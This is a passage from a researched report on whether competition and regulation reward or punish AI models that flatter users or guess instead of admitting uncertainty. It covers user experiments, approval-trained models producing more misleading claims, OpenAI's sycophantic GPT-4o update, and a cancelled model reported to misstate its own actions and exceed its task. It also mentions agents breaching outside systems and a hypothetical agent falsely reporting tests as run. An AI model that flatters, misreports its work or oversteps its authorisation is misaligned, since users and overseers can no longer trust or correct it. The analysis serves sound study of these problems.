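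Even ICLE, which would like uniform national rules, knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with both it and federal law. An agency also cannot create binding law simply by publishing its opinion. The Federal Communications Commission tried to enforce principles from one of its own policy statements against the internet provider Comcast, and a federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010. Trump's order separately called for legislation to override state laws, which would hardly be necessary if the FTC could override them on its own.

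Colorado's law would also have little effect on the assistants discussed here. According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, developers must document systems intended for important decisions, and businesses that use those systems must notify the people affected. The law excludes other systems, so it normally wouldn't cover a chatbot that answers a question about a rash.

### What the critics would accept

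Most of these critics want the FTC to keep pursuing false claims about what AI products can do, as it has in several cases. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also suggest three kinds of disclosure that might survive a constitutional challenge.

One is a standard model card, a short document that gives technical facts about a model in the way a nutrition label does for food. Another is publication of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything. These instructions already exist, so a company wouldn't have to describe its own values in words it disagrees with. In one 2026 study, 89% of participants supported at least some openness about them. (Trump's separate order on federal purchasing, Executive Order 14319, also lets vendors use this kind of disclosure.)

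Publishing system prompts would expose a crude instruction to favour one side, but it would reveal much less about whether a model guesses when it is unsure. A model mostly acquires that habit in training, and its prompt might include an instruction to be honest about uncertainty even though it had been trained to answer anyway.

Test results would be more informative on this point. The three groups think current benchmarks are too flawed for the law to require them, but they would let the FTC use them to check claims companies choose to make. If a company advertised its assistant as the least likely to invent facts, the FTC could ask for the results behind the claim. This would keep officials out of disputes over individual answers. But companies could still say nothing about their error rates, and those with high rates probably would say nothing.

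### The argument that competition already rewards accuracy

Some critics add an economic argument, which would apply even if the constitutional one failed. ICLE argues that companies already have a reason to be accurate, because users can compare assistants and stop using those that disappoint them. It cites Google's image generator, which produced historically false pictures of people in February 2024. After heavy public criticism, Google quickly suspended and revised the feature without an order from any regulator.

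Sayyed makes a similar point about enforcement. Under FTC policy, the market restrains deception about products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, so the agency should look closely before bringing a case about one. Many AI services are cheap and people use them constantly, and outsiders test new models almost as soon as they appear. Sayyed concedes that some answers are harder for users to evaluate than others.

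That concession matters because an error in a private answer about tenancy law is harder to notice than one in Google's pictures, which millions of people could look at and anyone could tell had something wrong with them. ICLE's argument also depends on users switching when an assistant doesn't satisfy them, but users who check few answers may leave the better product for one that guesses, as in the worked example.

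The argument is more convincing for business customers, as Xing accepted and the model by Iyidogan and Ozkes suggests. But ICLE writes about consumers, and unlike the customers in that model, consumers don't notice every hallucination.

Consumers might still benefit from what businesses demand. If a developer builds a model that flags uncertain answers to pass a bank's tests, users on the free tier may get the same model. But a developer can tune separate versions for separate audiences, as Meta did with Llama 4.

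## Do users prefer less truthful assistants?

ICLE expects users to abandon an assistant that keeps getting things wrong, while Xing expects them to abandon one that keeps saying "I don't know". Several large experiments from 2025 and 2026 help to test these predictions.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. But people may sincerely want the truth and still enjoy something else more, so the experiments had them use or judge an assistant before measuring their preferences. Some experiments varied how often the assistant admitted uncertainty, which bears directly on Xing's prediction. Others varied how much it agreed with the user, and excessive agreement is a different fault from confident guessing.

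### How people rate an assistant that declines to answer

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults 18 questions about subjects such as health, law and finance, each with a reply from an AI system. In one group, the system answered every question, and half of its answers were false. In the other groups, it declined to answer two or four questions, and half of its remaining answers were false. Some participants in those groups saw only the refusal, while others also saw a reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information.

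Participants liked true answers best, false answers next and refusals least. The published figures imply average satisfaction of about 3.8 out of 5 for a true answer, 3.0 for a false one and 1.4 for a refusal. With those ratings, System A from the earlier example, which abstains on 30 of 100 questions, would average about 3.1, and System B, which guesses instead, would average about 3.6.

People rated the false answers about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.9 for the true ones, so this doesn't mean that they wanted answers they knew were wrong. Someone who thinks an answer is probably right has good reason to prefer it to no answer.

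Satisfaction with single replies was also a poor guide to what people thought of the whole system. At the end, participants rated its competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and said whether they intended to use it again. These ratings did not differ significantly between the system that never refused and those that did. This is only moderate evidence against Xing's prediction, because even the most cautious system refused 22% of the questions, not 30%, and a typical session lasted about 17 minutes. Participants also hadn't asked the questions themselves, so they lost little when they got no answer.

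One group, people who strongly dislike ambiguity, did rate the system that always answered about 0.4 points higher than those that sometimes refused. They were also worse than other participants at telling true answers from false ones, so they may be among the users who most need a system that sometimes refuses.

When a session had only two refusals, giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance.

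Nahar and colleagues also tested whether people trust a system's answers more if it sometimes admits that it can't answer. Participants did not rate those answers as more accurate, and the researchers conclude that users don't automatically read caution as good judgement. But participants would have been wrong to do so in this experiment, since half of the answers were false in every group. A real assistant that abstained when it was unsure would make fewer errors in its remaining answers, and users might eventually notice.

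### What admitted doubt does to reliance

People can dislike a cautious assistant and still take its advice more seriously. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. For each one, they made a choice, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. For one group, the AI twice displayed only "No advice available" in the middle of the session. The researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, where everyone got advice.

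Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53% of the recommendations succeeded when the AI sometimes stayed silent, compared with 38% when it always advised. Among everyone else, the silences lowered the rate from 73% to 68%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The researchers' explanation is that confident people find it tiring to weigh every recommendation against their own judgement, so occasional silences give them a rest, whereas less confident people were relying on the help.

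All the advice in this experiment was sound, so better answers did not cause the change in behaviour. The researchers had told participants that the AI would speak only when its input seemed useful, an explanation for silence that reflects better on the AI than "I don't know". Accepting advice is also different from choosing an assistant. Still, the result fits Xing's view that professional customers are more likely than the general public to tolerate abstention.

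*Learning from AVA* (2026) reports on interviews with professionals who used AVA, an AI assistant for policy and development research. Most of them preferred an explicit "I don't know" to speculation in high-stakes work, and some took it as a cue to rephrase the question. One disagreed and said that if the refusals continued, "I'm just going to go and use Google."

An assistant can also express doubt while still giving an answer. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. Lower reliance helps when the answer is wrong but hurts when it is right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) separates the two cases. When the researchers hedged exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance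 of correct turns did not change significantly. But when the AI placed the hedges using its own measure of uncertainty, it also hedged some correct turns, and people judged those turns less likely to be correct.

Hedging is therefore less risky for a company whose assistant is well calibrated than for one whose assistant hedges in the wrong places. But users must somehow learn which kind of assistant they have.

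Hedges could also change how often people check answers, and much of the argument about competition depends on how often they do. In a pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park, reported in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, people looked up the source for 30% of answers without "I'm not sure" and 70% of answers with it. The pilot had only six participants, so it proves very little, and a much larger experiment suggests that the effect depends on the format. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often. A more structured display led them to follow fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because they trusted the AI's stated uncertainty.

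### When an assistant stands its ground

Naveed and Fain studied agreement instead of abstention. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas by changing its instructions. The "objective" persona had to put accuracy ahead of agreement. Two sycophantic personas had to validate the user, one mildly and one with almost no regard for accuracy. The baseline had no extra instructions.

All four versions got 53% or 54% of ordinary knowledge questions right, but they differed when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. After several rounds, the objective persona was still right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic persona 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

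Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each talk to one persona about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. People were less satisfied with the objective persona than with the baseline (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26). They also found it less respectful than any of the others. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures. With about 50 people per persona, the study could have been too small to detect a slight advantage for the sycophantic personas, but there was no sign of a large one.

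In a second study, 198 people used the personas for feedback on emails they were writing. The quality of the finished emails didn't detectably differ between personas, so the objective persona's bluntness again had no visible benefit.

These results are weaker evidence that users prefer falsehood than the accuracy figures suggest. The people who rated the personas were discussing questions without a correct answer, and they never saw the objective persona keep a true answer that another would have abandoned. The objective persona also differed in style, since it was instructed to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise, be brief and say when it was unsure. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the persona expressed it. An equally firm but warmer assistant might have scored better.

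### Advice about personal conflicts

The appeal of flattery is clearest when people ask for advice about their own lives. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) reports two experiments on this. In one, 804 people imagined being the narrator of a dispute in which online readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took the narrator's side or agreed with the readers. In the other, 800 people talked with an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past.

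People who got the affirming AI became more convinced that they were right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 1 point in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by about 1.5 and 0.5 points. Yet they rated the replies 9% higher for quality, trusted the AI 6–9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

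In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the other AI to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which few people would enjoy. That AI was not necessarily more truthful, because the researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous kinds of conflict. The experiment compares approval with condemnation and does not show how people would have rated a balanced answer.

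In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal situation in short conversations with three unlabelled assistants. One affirmed the user's views, one challenged them, and one offered several perspectives without taking sides. When asked which assistant they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the affirming one, compared with about a third if they had picked at random.

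People who chose the affirming assistant tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to praise its objectivity. Many people apparently chose the assistant more for the conversation than for the quality of the advice, which is understandable after three exchanges about, say, a friendship. Still, 45.4% chose one of the less flattering assistants, so a company that offered one would have many potential customers.

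In a separate study of 228 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants considered understanding and validation much more important from friends or family than from AI. They valued practical information about equally from both. So what people said they wanted from AI doesn't match what most of the 500 chose, although the two studies had different participants.

### Decisions with money at stake

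*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a growing appetite for flattery. The researchers tested 1,510 American adults on 30 kinds of decision that economists often study. Some had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill, and others depended on personal preference, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Most of the decisions could affect what the participant earned.

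Each person faced ten decisions and first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, talked for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or talked with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Even the ordinary chatbot was one-sided, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The share was 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot, which also gave the right answer less often in tasks that had one.

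Participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less, rating it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on a five-point scale. The researchers also asked whether people wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation, and honoured the choice for a random 1% of participants, which gave everyone some reason to answer truthfully. People asked for the same one about 65% of the time, but the rate was 1.5 percentage points lower after the more sycophantic version. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 3 points to roughly no change. The study therefore can't establish that people avoid extra flattery, but it makes it unlikely that they seek it out in decisions like these.

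The underlying model mattered more than flattery. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2. Participants rated the newer model 0.18 points more useful and were over 5 percentage points more likely to want to use it again. A company that wants users to return would apparently gain more by improving its model than by making it more flattering.

Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether the industry's models were becoming more flattering. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment. One-sidedness has not trended upward since 2024. The test covered only first replies about economic decisions, so it might miss changes in how assistants handle long conversations or personal matters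 such as divorce.

### Whether users see through flattery

Flattery also did less damage to these decisions than experts had expected. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers how a sycophantic chatbot would affect people who leaned in opposite directions, and 82% predicted it would push their decisions further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect either way. The ordinary one brought their decisions closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's decisions vary.

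Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. Suppose Ann and Ben are estimating the same quantity. Ann leans towards 70 and Ben towards 30, while the chatbot's evidence points to 50. The chatbot shifts its answers 10 points towards the user's view, so it tells Ann 60 and Ben 40. Both expect this, correct for it and settle on 50.

Now suppose that a new version shades its answers by 30 points. It tells Ann 80 and Ben 20. If they still correct for only 10 points, they end up at 70 and 30, exactly where they started. A newcomer who had never noticed the shading would make no correction and would be misled even by the ordinary version. (These figures are invented, and they assume that people adopt the corrected answer in full.)

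In the experiment, the ordinary chatbot also drew people together, while the more sycophantic one didn't. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users did, which is what we would expect if experience teaches people to discount flattery. But Conlon and Schwardmann inferred the discounting from people's decisions, and other explanations could fit, such as that regular users might just be better at getting useful information out of a chatbot.

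The experiments by Cheng and colleagues give some reason to doubt that users correct for flattery. Participants who used an affirming AI called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as those who used a disapproving one. People who thought they were getting a neutral opinion probably didn't correct for flattery. Correcting for it may be easier when the subject is a tax bill than when it is a quarrel, because people want to believe they behaved well in a quarrel.

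If users discount flattery, a company gains little by adding more of it, but it might not gain much by removing it either, at least at first. If an honest chatbot told Ann 50, she would still subtract 10 points for flattery. Until users learned that the new assistant didn't flatter them, its honest answers could mislead them more than the flattering ones did.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the four studies of sycophancy.

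| Study | Subject | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naveed and Fain | Policy questions | Objective, ordinary and sycophantic assistants | Lower ratings for the objective one; no gain from extra sycophancy |
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Affirming and disapproving assistants | Higher ratings for the affirming one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal situations | Affirming, neutral and challenging assistants | 54.6% chose the affirming one |
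| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 economic decisions | Ordinary and more sycophantic assistants | Slightly lower ratings for the more sycophantic one |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies compared different things. The first three studies each included an assistant that agreed with users less than ordinary products do, and people liked that assistant less. Conlon and Schwardmann instead compared an ordinary level of flattery with a higher one, and users did not approve of the higher one any more. Naveed and Fain made both comparisons in one experiment and got both results. Approval may therefore rise with agreement up to about the level of today's assistants, then level off or fall slightly. If so, companies have little reason to make their assistants more sycophantic, but a company that made its assistant much less sycophantic could get lower ratings.

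What users want probably also depends on the subject. People discussing a personal problem may reasonably want to feel understood, while people working out a tax bill mainly need the right figure. Participants in the economic experiment were keener to consult the AI on tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones. But none of the studies made the same comparison on both kinds of subject, so their results don't separate the effect of the subject from that of the comparison.

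Whether people's choices had real consequences explains less than one might expect. Only Conlon and Schwardmann gave participants a reason to choose carefully, and it was a weak one, because their choices had only a 1% chance of affecting one short conversation. The same participants' ratings, which had no consequences, pointed in the same direction as their choices.

Most of these findings also come from a single sitting, and people might tire of flattery with longer use. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 1,364 people over three weeks. Three groups each had 12 conversations about personal matters with an affirming, neutral or challenging assistant, and a fourth group had none. People with the affirming assistant felt more understood by it from the start, and that feeling grew. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the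 neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they might not connect this with the assistant.

About 16% of the people with an assistant dropped out before finishing. The rate did not differ significantly between the three styles, even though people enjoyed the neutral and challenging assistants less. This may be because the researchers were paying them to stay.

### Real switching between products

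Nobody in these experiments switched from one product to another. The researchers assigned most participants an assistant and paid them to use it. The 500 people who could choose did so after a few minutes, paid nothing, and didn't have to keep using the assistant they picked. Real users also consider price, speed, habit and their saved conversations, so a half-point difference in satisfaction might or might not be enough to make them switch.

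Users in these studies also had little chance to learn which assistant to trust. In the finance experiment, for example, participants never found out whether the AI had been right. Over months of real use, people discover some errors, and a user who missed a tax deadline because the assistant guessed confidently may come to value caution. The experiments were too short to show how often that happens.

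Records of real conversations can fill only part of this gap. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they show what users say next but little about what users privately believe or later decide. Someone who stops replying may have got a good answer, given up, or opened a rival's app.

Xing's prediction therefore remains untested in its original form. To test it, researchers would need to give some users an assistant that abstains when it is unsure and others one that guesses, let both groups ask their own questions for several months, and count how many in each group leave. That would be hard without help from a company that runs an assistant, since only the company can change the product and see who renews.

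## Do companies trade truthfulness for users?

Companies can see which users stay and which leave, so their decisions about which version of an assistant to release offer another way to test the argument about competition. It would be strong evidence if a company chose a less truthful version because it expected that version to win or keep more users. An untruthful product isn't enough evidence by itself, because the company may have rushed its release or not known how to build a better one.

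### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, imitated that choice in a laboratory. They took two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained them to win over simulated audiences. (The title refers to an essay by Scott Alexander in which Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, stands for competition that leaves everybody worse off.)

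In the sales task, a model read the description of an electronic product on Amazon and wrote two pitches for it. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated customers, who each chose the pitch they would buy from. El and Zou then trained the model further on the winning pitch and the reasoning behind it. They used 1,024 products for training and 1,024 others for testing. The other two tasks worked the same way. In one, the models wrote speeches for real congressional candidates, and simulated voters chose between the speeches. In the other, they wrote posts about news articles for simulated social media users.

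All the prompts included an instruction to be truthful. The sales prompt required a pitch that stayed "true to the provided description", the election prompt required the model to be faithful to the candidate's biography, and the social media prompt called for as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts".

The table gives results for the more successful of two training methods, in which the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. GPT-4o judged which messages were misleading.

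| Setting | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

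One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article reported at least 78 deaths. The share of Qwen's speeches that used populist language also rose from 26.7% to 29.9%.

The study's best-known figures make these changes sound larger than they were. Its summary reports a 7.5% boost in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation on social media. The boost is a win rate 7.5 points above an even split, and the disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. In sales, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13. The summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two versions of Llama that El and Zou trained differently. In the version with the 6.3% gain, misleading pitches rose by only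 5.7%.

Popularity and misleading claims didn't always rise together either. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained fewer invented figures. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading (1.4%, up from 0.9%) but won only 50.1% of their contests, so misleading more brought almost no advantage. Further training can make a model careless about facts for reasons unrelated to what the audience likes. A model trained on randomly chosen pitches instead of winning ones would be a useful comparison.

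The test for disinformation was also crude. It checked whether a message contained a number that wasn't in the source, so it would miss a false claim without a number and flag a true figure that the model drew from elsewhere. Across all the kinds of bad behaviour in the study, GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 88 of 100 sampled cases.

The results also varied with how the simulated audience members were described. In the original experiment, each member had a short biography, and one was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training still made the models more popular, but its effect on their honesty was less consistent. Misleading sales pitches increased by 18% on average, while election disinformation didn't change on average. Social media disinformation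 increased in only one of the four trained models.

El and Zou also tested some of the sales pitches on people. Across 925 choices by 38 participants, people preferred the trained Llama's pitch 56.2% of the time, very close to the simulation's 55.9%, so the simulated customers were a good guide to what people find persuasive. But the participants saw only the two pitches, which gave them little chance of catching a false claim, and they never had to use a disappointing product. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to punish fabrications. Whether users check claims also determines whether System A or System B wins in the worked example.

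The experiment shows that training on approval can increase falsehoods even when the instructions forbid them. It is weaker evidence about the effect of competition between companies, since a monopolist that trained its model this way would get the same result. Competition matters if it gives a company a reason to train its model this way. The tasks also involved persuasion, so the result may not apply when an assistant has nothing to sell, such as when it answers a question about a rash.

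When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, but it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI also trained a model on approval that spring. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days later because it had made the model markedly more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

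OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the April update to ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight of each measure affects what the model learns. The April update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy.

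The weight given to user approval can determine whether an honest or a flattering reply scores higher overall. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main measure and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If approval counts for 50%, the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering reply wins whenever approval counts for more than a third of the total, even though the honest reply scores higher on the main measure.

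Before the launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that people liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required before a launch measured it.

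OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because of positive signals from users, even though some of its testers were uneasy about it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". In a passage that a user copied to OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers' judgments, and try some updates on volunteers first. It also promised that hallucination, deception and unreliability could each block a launch, even if A/B test results were good. Until then, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases, so it could have released a model it knew made things up without breaking its own rules.

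This is unusually direct evidence that approval can outweigh other concerns. OpenAI trained the model on approval, measured approval, and then decided on that basis. But the update's known fault was sycophancy, and OpenAI didn't report whether the model also stated more falsehoods or abstained less often.

The A/B test doesn't show that users wanted flattery either. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data, and users may have liked those changes. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment makes this explanation more plausible, because adding flattery didn't increase approval. Their comparison of 102 other models also found no rise in one-sidedness since 2024, whereas one would expect a rise if companies were competing to flatter.

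OpenAI's account doesn't mention competitors. The lack of a test for sycophancy and the company's belief that the update was fairly subtle explain much of what happened. It would be easier to blame competition if OpenAI had found the sycophancy beforehand and released the model anyway. But a company has good reason to describe its own failure as a mistake rather than a strategy.

The quick withdrawal suggests that OpenAI would not accept every fault that users seemed to like. But extreme flattery is easy to spot, and many people who got absurd praise for a bad idea posted it online. ICLE's argument that public embarrassment disciplines companies is therefore stronger here than for mistakes in private answers.

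### Daily users as a target

Later reporting gave competition a larger role. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), The New York Times reported that OpenAI chose the April update from several candidates partly because people who tried it were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. According to the same article, the head of ChatGPT warned staff in October 2025 about intense competitive pressure and told them that a newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

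OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it repeated this when it announced advertising in January 2026. Both accounts could be true, because a person who opens the app for two minutes every morning adds to the number of daily users but adds very little to time spent.

The reported memo is better evidence of competitive pressure than anything in OpenAI's own account, because it connects a safer product, dissatisfied users and a growth target. It doesn't show that OpenAI made its assistant less truthful to reach the target. The safety changes mainly concerned users who were in distress or emotionally dependent on the chatbot, so OpenAI could reverse some of them without changing how often the model guessed. It could also attract daily users with faster replies or new features.

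OpenAI's published framework for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause in April 2025. The clause shows that at least one company expects competition to put pressure on its standards. No such clause exists for hallucination, perhaps because there was no fixed requirement to relax.

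### False answers and refusals in public audits

If companies lose users when their assistants say "I don't know", we would expect assistants to decline fewer questions over time and to get some of the additional answers wrong. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found this pattern in 2025. It had been testing ten leading assistants on false claims circulating in the news. For each claim, its auditors asked a neutral question and one that assumed the claim was true, then made a request that someone spreading misinformation might make.

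| Assistant's response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 65% |

The assistants corrected more false claims, which made them more useful by one measure, but they also repeated almost twice as many as before. With a penalty of one point per error, their score would have fallen from 33 to 30, and with a penalty of three points, from −3 to −40.

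Web search could explain much of this apparent move from System A to System B. An assistant without search has little information about events after its developers collected its training text, so it is reasonable for it to decline questions about them. With search, it can answer, but it may also find websites set up to spread the false claim. NewsGuard itself pointed to search as a cause of both changes. Companies add search partly to compete, but users have good reasons to want current news, and adding search is different from teaching a model to bluff.

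The questions also changed between the two audits, because NewsGuard uses claims circulating at the time of each audit. Some of the earlier refusals may have been needless, and a more truthful assistant would have dropped those too. To separate these explanations, an auditor could put the same questions to the same assistant with search on and off. If it went back to declining with search off, that would suggest access to information mattered more than a new willingness to guess.

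The assistants also differed widely. In August 2025, Claude repeated 10% of the false claims, Gemini 17%, ChatGPT 40% and Perplexity, an AI search engine, 47%. Each percentage is based on only 30 prompts, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. The companies were competing in much the same market, so competition evidently didn't force them all to accept the same error rate.

Those results are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones NewsGuard tested. Artificial Analysis has figures on both errors and abstentions for late 2026, although it tests models on a fixed set of factual questions, not on false news stories. On its AA-Omniscience test, Claude Fable 5.2 gave half as many wrong answers in December as Claude Fable 5.1 had before October, but both left 9% of the questions unanswered.

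If competition were steadily reducing "I don't know" answers, we would expect that 9% to shrink. The comparison is rough because the set of questions changed in between, and it covers only one company, which sells largely to businesses.

The newer model made fewer errors mainly because it knew more, and a more knowledgeable model is easier to sell, so these figures don't show that Anthropic gave up users for honesty either. A company gives something up for honesty only when it releases a model that abstains where a rival would have guessed. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-5-mini, whose caution lowered its accuracy a few points below that of the older o4-mini. It is unknown whether OpenAI also lost users as a result.

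### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 to power ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. In September, it cancelled the launch because the model fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately.

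*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model did worse than its predecessor on tests of staying within its authorised task and of telling users what work it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, including "model laziness", but hadn't quite met the company's standard in those two areas.

Here a company withheld a model that was better in some respects, partly because it misled users. That is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the argument, that competition always overrides honesty. It also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode that deception could block a launch. By September 2026, OpenAI was publishing separate tests for deception. The table of contents of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test for deception in programming, a test of what the model tells users when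 its search tool is broken, and a section on hallucinations.

But the deception in this case is probably easier for users to discover than a confident wrong guess about a rash. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and run the tests, and the agent reports that the tests passed when it never ran them. The programmer will probably find out when the software fails. Customers who pay for such work then have a strong reason to leave, so a company might hold the model back simply to protect its sales. Nobody has reported that GPT-6.1 Astra gave more false answers to ordinary factual questions, or that OpenAI would have shelved it for doing so.

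OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Stanciuc notes that one of OpenAI's agents had gained access to an Australian government health portal in June and that others had breached the AI company Hugging Face in July. After those incidents, a model that exceeded its instructions would have been a serious liability even if it had described its work honestly. Because OpenAI cited both deception and exceeding instructions, outsiders can't tell whether deception alone would have stopped the release.

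The commercial cost may also have been modest. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and could keep selling it. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). A delay of a month or two could lose some customers, but OpenAI hasn't published figures showing how many.

A month before the cancellation, OpenAI had accepted another delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that it paused some work on its models over potentially critical cybersecurity risks, days after its main rival, Anthropic, had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to carry on. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Competition evidently left OpenAI some room to slow down, at least when the danger was severe and the public was already paying attention.

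In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the cancellation but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself. If a rival had been about to release a much better model, OpenAI could have weighed the same results differently, and users might never have known.

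## Does existing law make false answers costly?

OpenAI judged for itself whether GPT-6.1 Astra was good enough to sell. Courts and regulators can make such judgements instead of the company, or at least make a bad one expensive. But existing laws punish particular kinds of false statement, such as a misleading advertisement or a false accusation, and few forbid an assistant to guess. Their effect therefore depends on how many of an assistant's errors fall into those categories and how much each one costs the company.

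### Advertised error rates

The FTC has used Section 5 against companies it accused of exaggerating what their AI could do. One case concerned DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a human lawyer, and another IntelliVision's claims about the accuracy of its facial recognition software (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026, *Comments of Free Press*). Both companies settled in January 2025 by accepting consent orders that restrict what they do in future.

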